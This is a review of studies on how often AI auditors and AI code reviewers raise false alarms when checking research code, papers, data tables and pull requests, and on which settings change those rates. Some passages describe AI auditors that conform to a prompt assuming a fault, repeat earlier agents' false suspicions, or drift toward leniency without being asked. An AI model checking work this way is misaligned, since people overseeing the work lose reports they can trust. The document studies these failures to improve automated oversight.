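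Four false alarms are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 779 valid numbers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 1.3%, but many of them came from the same runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. The two auditors also disagreed more in the rest of the study than on the eight papers. Among all 7,332 submitted numbers that matched the published scores in the first round of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 369 and Claude Opus 5 rejected 173. Claude Opus 5 rejected none of the 1,952 produced by agents running on Claude Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 53 of those. The other papers have no human labels, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol's extra rejections were false alarms or faults that Claude Opus 5 missed.

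### Reading a whole repository

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave auditors 96 entire repositories, each with a report and code written by an automated research system, and asked them to decide whether the code supported the report. A repository counted as faulty if it had at least one mismatch, such as a result typed into a script by hand, a method that the code never implements, or leaked test labels. Three Claude models proposed mismatches, three of the researchers verified them, and the team also inspected the repositories in which the models had found none. They labeled 28 repositories faulty and 68 sound.

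They compared three auditors, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4: an adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor, which only reads; Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent; and their own system, ReAgent. The false-positive rate can be calculated from the accuracy and recall that the paper reports. The adapted auditor's accuracy was 31.25%, or 30 correct verdicts out of 96. Its recall was 100%, so it caught all 28 faulty repositories. The other 2 correct verdicts were on sound repositories, and it wrongly flagged the remaining 66 of the 68 sound ones.

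| Auditor | Faulty repositories flagged (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 | 97% | 30% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 69% | 29% |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 24% | 59% |

Flagging all 96 repositories without opening them would give a precision of 29%, so a flag from either of the first two auditors gave almost no information about whether the repository was faulty.

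The adapted auditor did far worse here than in its original test, perhaps partly because one objection of any kind was enough to flag a whole repository. It may also have done worse because Luo and colleagues instructed it to find methodological faults, while Shen and colleagues labelled only disagreements between report and code. Some of the 66 flags could therefore be fair complaints about problems the labels didn't cover.

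ReAgent can also run the code, but the figures in the table come from the step before it does so. Shen and colleagues credit the improvement to having ReAgent first list each claim in the report with its dataset, metric, settings and reported result. It then looks for the code that implements each claim and judges whether the two agree.

ReAgent correctly judged whether a rerun supported the reported numbers for 90.6% of the 96 repositories, compared with 79.2% for Codex. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers for 33 repositories, but in 8 of those the code still did something different from what the report described. ReAgent's reading step caught 7 of these 8 mismatches.

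Reruns can also cause false alarms. In one case, Codex ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that the claimed improvement was unverifiable. In another case, ReAgent obtained an image-quality score of 30.66 where the report gave 32.24, because a model file was actually a web page saved under the wrong name. ReAgent recorded the check as blocked, not as a mismatch. Shen and colleagues excluded 79 of their initial 188 repositories because a dataset or model file was unavailable, and an auditor that treated every failed rerun as a fault would flag many of those too.

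### Sixty-six small questions about each file

Another way to narrow the task is to split it into separate questions, as *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) does with 66 questions about a file of scientific Python code. One is whether the program computes the averages it uses for scaling on all the data before setting the test data aside, which leaks information about the test set. A large model writes the questions in advance, and a small model that fits on a single workstation graphics card answers them.

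Samsonau tested the tool on several kinds of code. In the tests below, a false positive is a wrong flag. Samsonau gives no false-positive rate for files without errors.

| Code under test | Who decided which flags were right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted bugs | A model | 58% | 85% |
| Public data-science notebooks, leakage in preprocessing | People | 65% | 100% |
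| The same notebooks, repeated use of the test set | People | 80% | 18% |
| 38 published papers, used while improving the questions | A model | 62% | Not measured |
| 35 published papers, held back until the end | A model | 54% | Not measured |

The same tool was right 97.7% of the time on short test files written for each question. Samsonau attributes its lower accuracy on real code to that code's abstractions and library-specific conventions. The tool also gave more false alarms when it read fragments of a program out of context, so Samsonau limited the tests on papers to files that contain a complete analysis.

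The tool was least reliable on its most serious findings, which a reviewer would feel obliged to check. On the first set of papers, the judging model confirmed only 5 of the 21 findings that the tool had rated critical, which include data leakage. It confirmed about 70% of the findings rated high or medium, such as a missing setting that makes results vary from run to run. For a few kinds of leakage, older tools that use fixed rules to trace data through the code do better. Samsonau cites two, one with 92.9% accuracy and the other with 93% precision.

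Precision on the first set of papers rose from 20% to 62% over three rounds of rewriting the questions. One question, meant to catch GPU code whose results vary slightly between runs, had flagged every program that used a GPU until a new version required evidence that the program was training a model. Wrong findings fell from 408 to 45, but confirmed findings also fell by about a quarter, from 116 to 85.

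These results look much worse than those of Wang and colleagues, but the two studies use different denominators. In its final form, the tool raised 52 unconfirmed flags on 119 files. If it asked all 66 questions about every file, those flags make up 0.7% of about 7,800 answers, which is close to the 0.5% of valid numbers that the two auditors wrongly rejected. The rate per file is much higher, because 52 flags spread at random over 119 files would land on about a third of them.

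### Checking the flags one by one

Some researchers let the auditor list whatever faults it finds and have people check only that list. This measures precision but not the share of sound work that the auditor flags, because nobody labels the sound items.

*SciCoQA* (2026) tested how well models find places where a paper and its code disagree, with researchers checking the findings for papers in their own field. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 94.1% of its findings, GPT-5 in 85.7%, and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B in 67.0%. Gemini's three mistakes came from a formula term lost when software converted the paper to text, an ambiguous passage in the paper, and a formula the model misremembered from another paper. GPT-OSS often misread the code, for example by failing to recognise a variable that had different names in the paper and the program. Each model found only 41% to 56% of the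 129 confirmed mismatches in the pooled results.

*Dude* (2026) describes a similar check on 20 recent papers, using GPT-5.4 in five different set-ups. Precision ranged from 68.7% to 93.8%. Codex had only 29% precision on Shen and colleagues' repositories, though it used the same model and was asked much the same question. The two studies may have set different thresholds for a mismatch. The 20 papers yielded 55 confirmed mismatches, nearly three each, whereas Shen and colleagues found a mismatch in fewer than a third of their repositories. If Shen and colleagues did not count small discrepancies, reports of them would have been false alarms in their study but correct findings in *Dude*.

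For experiment logs, the closest equivalent is the auditor by Siow and colleagues. One model read each log segment by segment and proposed violations, a model from a different company checked the proposals, and ordinary code confirmed that the cited log lines existed. The researchers tested the auditor on 60 runs, averaging about 800 steps, that 17 experts had labelled. They found that 87.1% of its findings were correct, meaning that the findings matched something the experts had recorded. A real violation that the experts overlooked would therefore count as a false alarm.

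The auditor was noticeably worse at categorizing problems than at finding them. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 85.2% to 72.5% when the category also had to match the experts'. Google manages Tricorder by scoring each category of finding and hiding the categories that score badly. The F1 drop weakens the case for managing a language-model auditor this way, because some wrong findings would count against a category they don't belong to.

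### Reviewers that see only the manuscript

Many tools read only the finished paper. In the first widely cited test of such tools, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted, and asked ten models to find the errors. Even the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of only 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

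o3's 6.1% precision may understate how many of its flags were correct, because Son and colleagues counted a flag as false unless it matched one of the 91 known errors. The two percentages imply that o3 raised nearly four flags per paper, and 76 of the 83 papers had only one known error. On one of those 76 papers, a reviewer that found the known error and three other genuine ones would have scored 25% precision. Son and colleagues thought genuine unlisted errors were highly unlikely, citing case studies in mathematics and materials science in which experts found that the models made the sort of mistakes students make.

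Later evidence suggests that they were too confident about this, at least for AI papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5 checker on published AI papers. Human reviewers read all 316 of its flags on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The checker raised about five flags per paper, not many more than o3 had. A newer model and a second pass that removed doubtful flags explain some of the difference in accuracy. The test also favoured the checker, because Bianchi and colleagues reviewed the flags themselves and used only papers in which it had flagged a potentially serious mistake. Of the 76 confirmed mistakes that the checker rated as substantive, the reviewers agreed with that rating for 62.

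Later tests have measured only detection. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reuses 26 of Son and colleagues' papers, and its grader checked only whether each report contained the known error, so extra flags were not penalized. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and Litvak states that the test did not measure false positives.

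Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms as the share of flags on clean papers that were clearly false. Apart from two small open models, all nine reviewers had rates below 9% on astrophysics papers, and six had rates below 10% on machine-learning papers. Some of the lowest rates came from reviewers that found few errors. With a one-sentence prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate on the machine-learning papers, 3.5%, but it caught only 11.1% of the errors the researchers had planted in other copies of the papers.

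The frontier systems were least reliable on mathematics, where 30% of their flags were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers. False flags made up 3% of those for general issues, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results. Mathematics accounted for half of all false positives in both fields.

Some of that gap may come from the judging. Computer algebra can show that a claimed equation error is not an error, but a complaint about an overstated conclusion is rarely clearly false. Zubeldia and colleagues counted ambiguous flags as not false, and before any judging, a model set aside criticisms that were tentative or open to interpretation. They checked mathematics flags with a module from their own reviewer, Skepthical, so a flaw in that module could make other reviewers' correct flags look false. People checked only a small part of the judging,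 on one paper, and they checked detection, not false positives.

### Why the rates run from 0.5% to 97%

The next table restates four of these results using the same two measures. The last column shows how common faults were among the items in each test.

| Auditor | One item | Sound items flagged | Flags that were wrong | Items with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, with logs and code | A project and one fault | 30% | 28% | 50% |
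| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | A reported number | 0.5% | 11% | 5% |
| Shen and colleagues, ReAgent | A repository | 24% | 41% | 29% |
| Samsonau, first set of papers | A file and one question | About 0.7% | 38% | At least 1% |

Samsonau's tool has one of the lowest rates in the third column and one of the highest in the fourth. This is the base-rate effect again, since the correct answer to nearly all of its questions is "no fault". A reviewer can't know what to expect from either column alone.

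Auditors seem to be wrong much less often when the question is narrow. Wang and colleagues' auditor had five permitted grounds for rejection, had to point to evidence, and let doubtful cases pass. Shen and colleagues' auditors could object to anything in a repository that fell under a broad heading, and one objection was enough. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern using a single model, which did best on leakage, a matter of fact, and worst on whether a benchmark was appropriate. But Samsonau's questions about critical faults were also narrow, and most of the resulting flags were wrong, perhaps because a small model that sees a single file cannot tell what happens to the data elsewhere.

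More evidence helps when it can settle the question. Code and logs cut false alarms about leakage from 56% to 22% but did not reduce those about post-hoc selection. Execution records let Wang and colleagues' auditors distinguish a measured time from an invented one. Evidence from a failed rerun can mislead, as Shen and colleagues' blocked case would have done if ReAgent had accepted the lower score uncritically.

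Planting faults changes recall directly, since an inserted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. It affects the measured false-positive rate mainly through the items that researchers leave unaltered. They assume those items are clean, but often they aren't. Samsonau's tool found 27 real bugs that nobody had planted in the generated scripts, and most of the flags on Dong's supposedly clean reports proved correct. Counting these correct findings as false alarms would overstate the false-positive rate.

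Natural faults avoid that problem, but the number found depends on how thoroughly people looked. Wang and colleagues' reviewers examined every number, whether or not an auditor had rejected it, so their 0.5% is probably the best-supported rate here, although it covers only eight papers. The studies treat doubtful flags differently. Wang and colleagues counted an uncertain verdict as no flag, Zubeldia and colleagues did not count ambiguous flags as false, and Samsonau counted uncertain findings as wrong. Samsonau's choice made little difference, since precision was 62% with the uncertain findings and 65% without them.

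Better models explain some of the spread, but how much is unclear. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on machine-learning papers, the share of flags judged false ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% across three leading models given the same long prompt. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrongly rejected the same number of results under Wang and colleagues' strict rules, and the adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor flagged nearly everything even though it ran on a newer model than the original. None of these studies ran an unmodified auditor on another study's test set, which would be the simplest way to separate the effect of the model from that of the test.

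## What makes the same auditor raise more or fewer false alarms?

The studies described so far differ in model, material and question all at once. Using a system called CrossAudit, Dong kept the test fixed and changed one auditor setting at a time, which gives a clearer picture of what drives the false-positive rate.

### CrossAudit and its test programs

In CrossAudit, one model writes files and a model from a different company audits them, grading each finding as a blocker or as advisory. Before the audit, code runs deterministic checks, such as whether every input file exists. Code also determines the verdict. A failed check blocks the work whatever the auditor reports. A blocker supported only by the auditor's judgment either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on a project setting.

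For the largest set of tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python exercises. It could see only some of each exercise's tests. Dong called a program defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and correct if it passed both. This gave 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones, of which 150 went into the test. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read the exercise, the visible tests and the program. A program counted as flagged if the auditor raised at least one blocker.

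The labels therefore come from running tests, not from a model's judgment. But the programs are tiny, with a median of 41 words of description and six lines of reference code, and the defective ones are hard cases because they had already passed the visible tests. The absolute rates are a poor guide to research code, though the effect of changing one setting is more likely to carry over.

### Reading the same program again

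On a single reading, the auditor flagged 10.7% of the defective programs and, by the ratios Dong reports, about 4.5% of the correct ones. When it read each program eight times, and one flag was enough to count, the rates were 30.0% and 16.0%. The eighth reading still added 1.9 points of recall, so more readings would probably have caught more of the defective programs. Adding eight readings by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, raised recall to 48.2% and the false-positive rate to 36.0%.

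Rereading helps only if the readings differ. CrossAudit set the temperature to zero for the Claude models, which makes a model pick its most likely wording every time, and left it unset for the OpenAI models. Eight readings raised recall over a single reading by 3.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 19.3 points for GPT-5.6 Terra. Because the models and their temperature settings both differed, the study can't show which caused the gap. The same problem affects all its comparisons between Claude and OpenAI models on these exercises.

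When an auditor reads the same work several times, counting any objection can only add flags. A majority vote could remove some, but only if the auditor's mistakes vary between readings. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested majority voting on 114 pairs of hardware circuit descriptions, each with one correct and one buggy version. Taking the majority of five answers from the same model left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 points, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 93–94% of the circuits.

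When readings differ, voting lowers recall. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. A majority vote kept precision at 86–93%, but recall was only 38–63% because the models seldom picked the same step. In *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a model instead combined several reviews of the same change to ordinary software. This raised F1 markedly, whether the reviews came from one model or several.

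A second review by a different model may also find more errors than a second review by the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. The experiment also doesn't clearly show how using a different model affects false alarms, because it counts correct findings about unplanted errors as false.

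### One more sentence in the instructions

Dong added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover. Over eight readings, recall rose from 30.0% to 60.9% and the false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 36.7%. Over four readings with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same sentence raised recall by 20.9 points and the false-positive rate by 8.0 points.

Most auditors would probably gain less recall than this from a change of wording. Every defective program in this test had passed the visible tests, so the added sentence told the auditor where to look. The extra flags also did not clearly lead to better code. After the writing model revised its programs once in response to the findings, the share that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher with the added sentence than without it (95% interval −0.9 to +12.1).

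Instructions that assume a fault can cause many more false alarms. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes auditors that read the records of several AI agents working in sequence and had to decide whether one of them had introduced a defect. An early version of the instructions stated that a defect had been introduced. On clean records in which no agent had raised an alarm, the auditors agreed 62% of the time in one set-up and 83% in the other. The researchers treated those figures as a measure of obedience and changed the instructions to say that there might be no defect. An audit prompt that opens with "find the bugs in this experiment" makes much the same assumption as the early version.

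The auditor still raised some false alarms under the neutral instructions. It claimed a defect in 74.7% of the clean records in which one of the Claude agents had already raised a false alarm, but in only 40.4% of the records that contained a defect. An auditor that can read earlier agents' suspicions may just repeat them.

Two studies found opposite effects from asking the auditor to explain itself. In one, by Jin and Chen, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one set of exercises when asked only whether each program met its requirement. It rejected 73.2% when also asked to explain any fault and supply a fix. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. When asked for explanations and fixes, both models also accepted fewer faulty programs.

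Mahmud found that reasoning can reduce false alarms if it comes before the verdict. When the twelve models tested gave the verdict first and the reason afterwards, they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct circuits. For three models that gave short answers, moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step, but still after the verdict, lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Both changes together raised it by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected fewer correct circuits.

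These results can be partly reconciled because Jin and Chen's longer prompts asked for a yes-or-no verdict first, so the explanation came too late to change it. This order doesn't explain why rejections rose. Perhaps a request for a fix suggests to the model that something needs fixing.

Two open models raised fewer false alarms on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, according to *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026). The share of correct solutions they rejected fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one model and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other. Reasoning took about 18 times as much generated text.

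The paper's main experiment tested how the conversation before an audit affects the result. Three models each received a record of their own earlier audit of a different solution, followed by a repair. Compared with an unrelated conversation of the same length, this lowered the false-positive rate by 2.8 to 11.5 points for every model and every wording of the instructions. Detection of faulty solutions also fell, by 0.3 to 1.6 points on the main wording relative to no earlier conversation. The models mostly became less likely to flag anything, and did not get measurably better at telling sound work from faulty work.

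Here the shift helped, because a hand check of 50 false alarms from one model found that 41 were simply wrong. But nobody had asked for it, and an auditor that goes through a long run file by file in one conversation could drift in the same way. Two other models showed no drop in false alarms, and one of them raised more. The researchers had set these two aside because explicit instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected them.

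### Which findings count

The decision rule, which turns findings into a verdict, can reverse the ranking of two auditors. When Dong counted only blockers, eight readings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4 of the 110 defective programs, against 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra. When any finding counted, Sonnet flagged 65 and GPT-5.6 Terra 38. Sonnet raised many findings but graded few as blockers. Dong made the second comparison afterwards by regrading stored findings, so it is exploratory.

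The next table shows what a reader would receive under each setting. It assumes 1,000 programs, 108 defective and 892 correct, which is the mix Claude Haiku 4.5 produced after the visible tests.

| Auditor and setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Right flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading, blockers only | 10.7% | About 4.5% | 12 | 40 | 22% |
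| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, blockers only | 30.0% | 16.0% | 32 | 143 | 18% |
| The same, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 37 | 172 | 18% |
| The same, blockers only, with the extra sentence | 60.9% | 36.7% | 66 | 327 | 17% |
| Three models, twenty readings, blockers only | 48.2% | 36.0% | 52 | 321 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings, blockers only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 64 | 303 | 17% |

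The number of flags varies more than tenfold, from 34 to 393, while precision stays between 12% and 22%, though the 12% is based on only nine flagged programs. These settings mostly control how much the auditor reports, and none makes it much better at separating defective programs from correct ones. Someone choosing the most selective setting would use the single reading and miss nine in ten defects.

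A team might instead tell the auditor how bad each kind of mistake is and let it choose its own threshold. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 proposed changes to ordinary software, half of which failed their tests. Four AI reviewers were asked to estimate the probability that each change would fail and to accept or reject it. If accepting a bad change is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best policy is to reject any change with a failure probability above 1/11, or about 9%. The probability estimate should not depend on how bad the mistakes are, because the code is the same.

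When the prompt stated a ten-to-one cost ratio between the two kinds of error and the matching threshold, the reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average compared with a prompt that gave equal costs. Part of that shift was ordinary variation between runs, and for one of the four reviewers the rest was too small to distinguish from zero. Another reviewer, Mistral Medium 3.5, often reported the threshold itself as its estimate. All four reviewers' decisions cost more than rejecting every change would have.

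Kudum and colleagues recommend asking the model only for an estimate and applying the costs in ordinary code. This reduced losses for all four reviewers, but none was useful at ten-to-one costs because the rule accepted at most 2.25% of the changes.

### Naming the step under audit

The change in task text nearly halved Dong's false alarms on scientific code and, unlike the settings above, also made each flag more informative. The programs came from SciCode, a benchmark that splits research problems into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. The auditor did not see the tests. When the task was the whole research problem, it flagged 87.7% of the 81 defective programs and 68.7% of the 150 correct ones over eight readings. Dong then named the single step as the thing to deliver, moved the wider problem to the end as background and told the auditor to leave earlier steps alone.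 With those changes, it flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

Recall was 1.3 times the false-positive rate before the change and 2.0 times after it. If one program in ten were defective, precision would rise from 12% to 18%. Some of the lost recall may have come from invalid complaints, because an auditor that complains that one step does not solve the whole problem will make the same complaint about defective programs, and each of those complaints counted as a catch. The fall in recall could also be chance, since a test that accounts for several programs coming from the same problem gives a p-value of 0.06.

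Dong changed several parts of the text at once and ran the two versions one after the other, so the study doesn't show which part mattered. But the correct programs were identical in both versions, so it's still fairly clear that an auditor needs to know what a script was supposed to do. This matters for AI-run research, where an audit will often look at one script from a larger project.

SciCode's labels are less reliable than those of the Python exercises. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had specialists review the benchmark's 65 test problems. The specialists found 263 defects, 192 of which cause a correct solution to fail. Dong included a step only if at least one of three attempts had passed its tests, which excludes steps that are impossible to pass. But some of the 81 programs labeled defective may still be correct, and an auditor that correctly raised no alarm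 about them would have been marked as missing a defect.

### Ordinary code against a model

Dong compared the model auditor with deterministic checks on reported results and data tables. The results study started from 74 correct SciCode programs, each with a run log, a results file and a short report. The report cited a source file and line for every number, and a check written in ordinary code compared each number with its source. Dong then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log no longer agreed. In the other 25, the same false value appeared in all three.

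For the data study, Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows each from four public tables on concrete strength, aircraft noise, power-plant output and superconductors. Dong added a fault to half of them, such as duplicated rows or a column with mixed units. A validation program, written from the tables' documentation before the samples existed, checked for problems such as impossible values and duplicates. In both studies, the model auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra, which read each item four times.

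| Items | Flagged by deterministic checks | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 49 reports that disagree with their files | 49 | Not a fair comparison |
| 25 consistent fabrications | 0 | 23 |
| 74 clean reports | 0 | 12 |
| 140 faulty data tables | 92 | 65 |
| 140 clean data tables | 0 | 4 |

The first row has no figure for the model because the prompt included the results of the checks. The zero for clean reports is less impressive than it looks because Dong included a report in the clean set only if it passed the checks.

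Comparing documents cannot reveal a false number that they all share. The model usually caught these errors by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be about 1, but the report gave 1,000. Rerunning the program worked better than either method, exposing every fault except four, where the true value was so close to zero that the comparison treated the false value as equal to it. But these programs were small enough to rerun with little compute, unlike many machine-learning experiments.

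Together, the two methods caught 112 of the 140 faulty data tables. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with some shuffled values in the target column, faults that show up only when many rows are compared. It was better at finding faults that require some knowledge of the subject. In one table, it flagged a mean radius of 1.6 as impossible for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. Dong had converted the mean to a different unit. The model alone flagged 20 of the faulty tables, and its findings included the actual fault in 18 of them.

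The rate of false alarms depended heavily on which model did the auditing. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written the programs in the other studies, flagged nearly half of the clean tables, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 2.9%. But on scientific code with the reworded task, Haiku flagged only 18.0% of correct programs, compared with 36.0% for Terra. A model's low false-positive rate on one kind of material is therefore poor evidence of its rate on another.

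### When the clean items are not clean

Eight of the model's 12 flags on supposedly clean reports were correct, as described earlier, and exposed mistakes Dong had made in building the test. The model caught the false sentence about inputs in seven of the nine reports that contained it, and the wrong unit label in two of four. It caught both errors in one report.

Trial runs had already exposed other mistakes of this kind. In the results study, the auditor objected that the report described a run that none of the supplied files could have performed. Dong added the missing script and discarded the trial readings. In the data study, one column had different names in a table and its documentation. The files were also outside the folder under audit at first, so the system told the auditor there was nothing to check. An evaluator who had not looked into these objections would have published a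 false-positive rate inflated by their own errors.

The distortion varies too much to correct with a fixed discount. On the Python exercises, Dong ran eight fresh readings of the 150 correct programs, and the auditor flagged 20. A model then extracted the specific inputs mentioned in the findings, and Dong ran each program and the official solution on them. The outputs differed for 2 programs and matched for 9. The other 9 remain undecided because their findings gave no testable input, but few of the 20 flags seem to have identified a real fault.

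Wrongly labeling examples as faulty distorts recall in the same way. Mahmud found that 6 of 120 supposedly buggy circuits behaved like the correct version and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for 59 of the twelve models' 118 apparent misses. In Dong's study, three models did not flag 57 of the 110 defective Python programs in any reading. Two models reviewed these misses and agreed that in 44 cases the exercise did not specify the behavior that the hidden test checked.

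Models made all such judgments in Dong's study. Dong is the only author, and an AI agent running on Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the experiments under Dong's direction. The agent also judged which of the 12 flags were correct. Anyone can open the files and check where a program gets its inputs, but whether an exercise determines the right answer is more open to dispute. GPT-6 Astra, which reviewed every report, was also one of the auditors compared.

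In a side experiment on rewording the exercises, the auditor read the wrong program 384 times. None of the automated safeguards caught the mistake because they only checked that each version of the experiment used the same program, which it did. The agent noticed the problem while reading a rating sheet, where a program returned the value that its hidden test was supposed to reject.

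## How much of what AI code reviewers say do developers act on?

Labelled tests measure how well an auditor does on items that somebody has checked. Companies that run AI reviewers every day can also track what developers do with the findings. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary software, and most of it concerns comments on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that people review before merging. The published figures are hard to reconcile. Engineers at one company marked under 1% of an AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, while developers on GitHub acted on under 1% of the comments from one popular tool.

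### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI trained a version of Codex to review code and runs it on every pull request inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote by itself, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. On pull requests written by people the figure is 53%, and among OpenAI's own staff it is 52.7%. More than 80% of the reactions left on the comments are positive.

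The gap between 46% and 53% could mean the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people care less about fixing code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues treat the two rates as similar and conclude that the reviewer still works on code from the same underlying model. But when they tested it on bugs people had already confirmed, it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in model-written code.

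The team put precision ahead of recall, accepting that the tool would miss somewhat more bugs, because it believed developers would bypass a noisy reviewer. It weighed the expected value of each finding against the effort of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. OpenAI tolerates more false alarms from the automated checks it uses while training its coding models, where no developer has to read them.

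The reviewer also improved when it had more context. Most earlier tools read only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When GPT-5 worked this way, people who rated its reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects found that it caught many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and special training for review helped further. The drop in false alarms is unsurprising, since missing context was a major cause of them in the security tools described earlier.

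Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that uses several agents to look for bugs in each pull request in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false positives, and rank the rest by severity. Anthropic runs it on nearly all its own pull requests. The share that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark under 1% of the findings as incorrect. The reviewer reports findings on 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and on 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

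The rise from 16% to 54% measures coverage, and it would have been just as large if every new comment had been wrong. Only the 1% figure bears on correctness, and the announcement doesn't state how many findings engineers gave a verdict on. An engineer with seven or eight findings on a large change may well fix three and leave the rest without a verdict.

### Counts from other companies and from GitHub

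Developers ignored most comments from older AI reviewers. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 review tools that run automatically on GitHub and collected 22,326 comments from 178 established projects. Only four tools left enough comments for a detailed comparison. The researchers compared 4,486 comments from these four with 1,166 that people had written in the same projects over the same period. They used one language model to judge whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another to judge whether the code's author had carried it out before the merge. On a sample that people had also labelled, the models' final labels were correct about 90% of the time.

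Developers acted on 60% of the human comments and, depending on the tool, on 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments. Much of the difference comes from comments that make no specific suggestion. These made up 40% of the comments from the most widely used tool, which comments file by file. The tool with the highest rate attaches its comments to particular lines. Among comments that did make a specific suggestion, developers acted on about 25% of that tool's and about 75% of the human ones. Most of the tools ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so the low rates are a poor guide to how often developers would act on a current tool's comments.

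*What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (Goldman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,000 of the comments that the software company Atlassian's own AI code reviewer made in June and July 2025. It counted a comment as resolved if a later commit changed the exact line the comment was attached to. Developers resolved 43.3% of comments on readability, 41.9% on bugs, 36.2% on maintainability and 28.6% on design. A language model sorted the comments into these types, and its labels agreed only moderately with people's, so the smaller differences may not be real.

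The share of comments that developers act on also depends on which projects use the tool. At Atlassian, it fell from about 40% to about 33% after the company extended its tool from a limited set of repositories to all of them. It recovered when the company retrained a model behind the tool on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000. Atlassian describes the drop as a loss of precision, although it measured how often developers changed the code.

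Developers at the appliance maker Beko appear far more receptive. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian et al., 2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests from three of the company's software projects, 1,568 of them opened after Beko introduced a GPT-4 reviewer. Beko required pull request authors to label every comment before merging. They marked 73.8% of 1,408 labelled comments "Resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% "Won't fix", meaning the comment was faulty or nobody could implement it. The share marked "Resolved" was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

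The 73.8% may be too high. It implies about 1,040 resolved comments, but the researchers counted only 157 commits after the reviewer had commented, 88 of them before any human comment. If both counts cover the same pull requests, each commit resolved more than six comments on average. Cihan and colleagues point out that one commit can address several comments, but they also suspect that some developers clicked "Resolved" when another label was correct. Requiring a label makes this more likely, because any of the closing labels lets the developer go ahead with the merge.

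Pull requests at Beko also took longer to close, averaging 8 hours 20 minutes, up from 5 hours 52 minutes. The time rose in two projects and fell by about half in the third. Cihan and colleagues compared periods before and after the tool arrived, without a control group, so other changes at the company may have contributed. Developers could have spent the extra time making useful fixes or reading bad comments. Human reviewers did not write significantly fewer comments, and the tool added an average of 3.65 per pull request. One developer complained that "sometimes the mistakes it thinks it finds are not mistakes at all."

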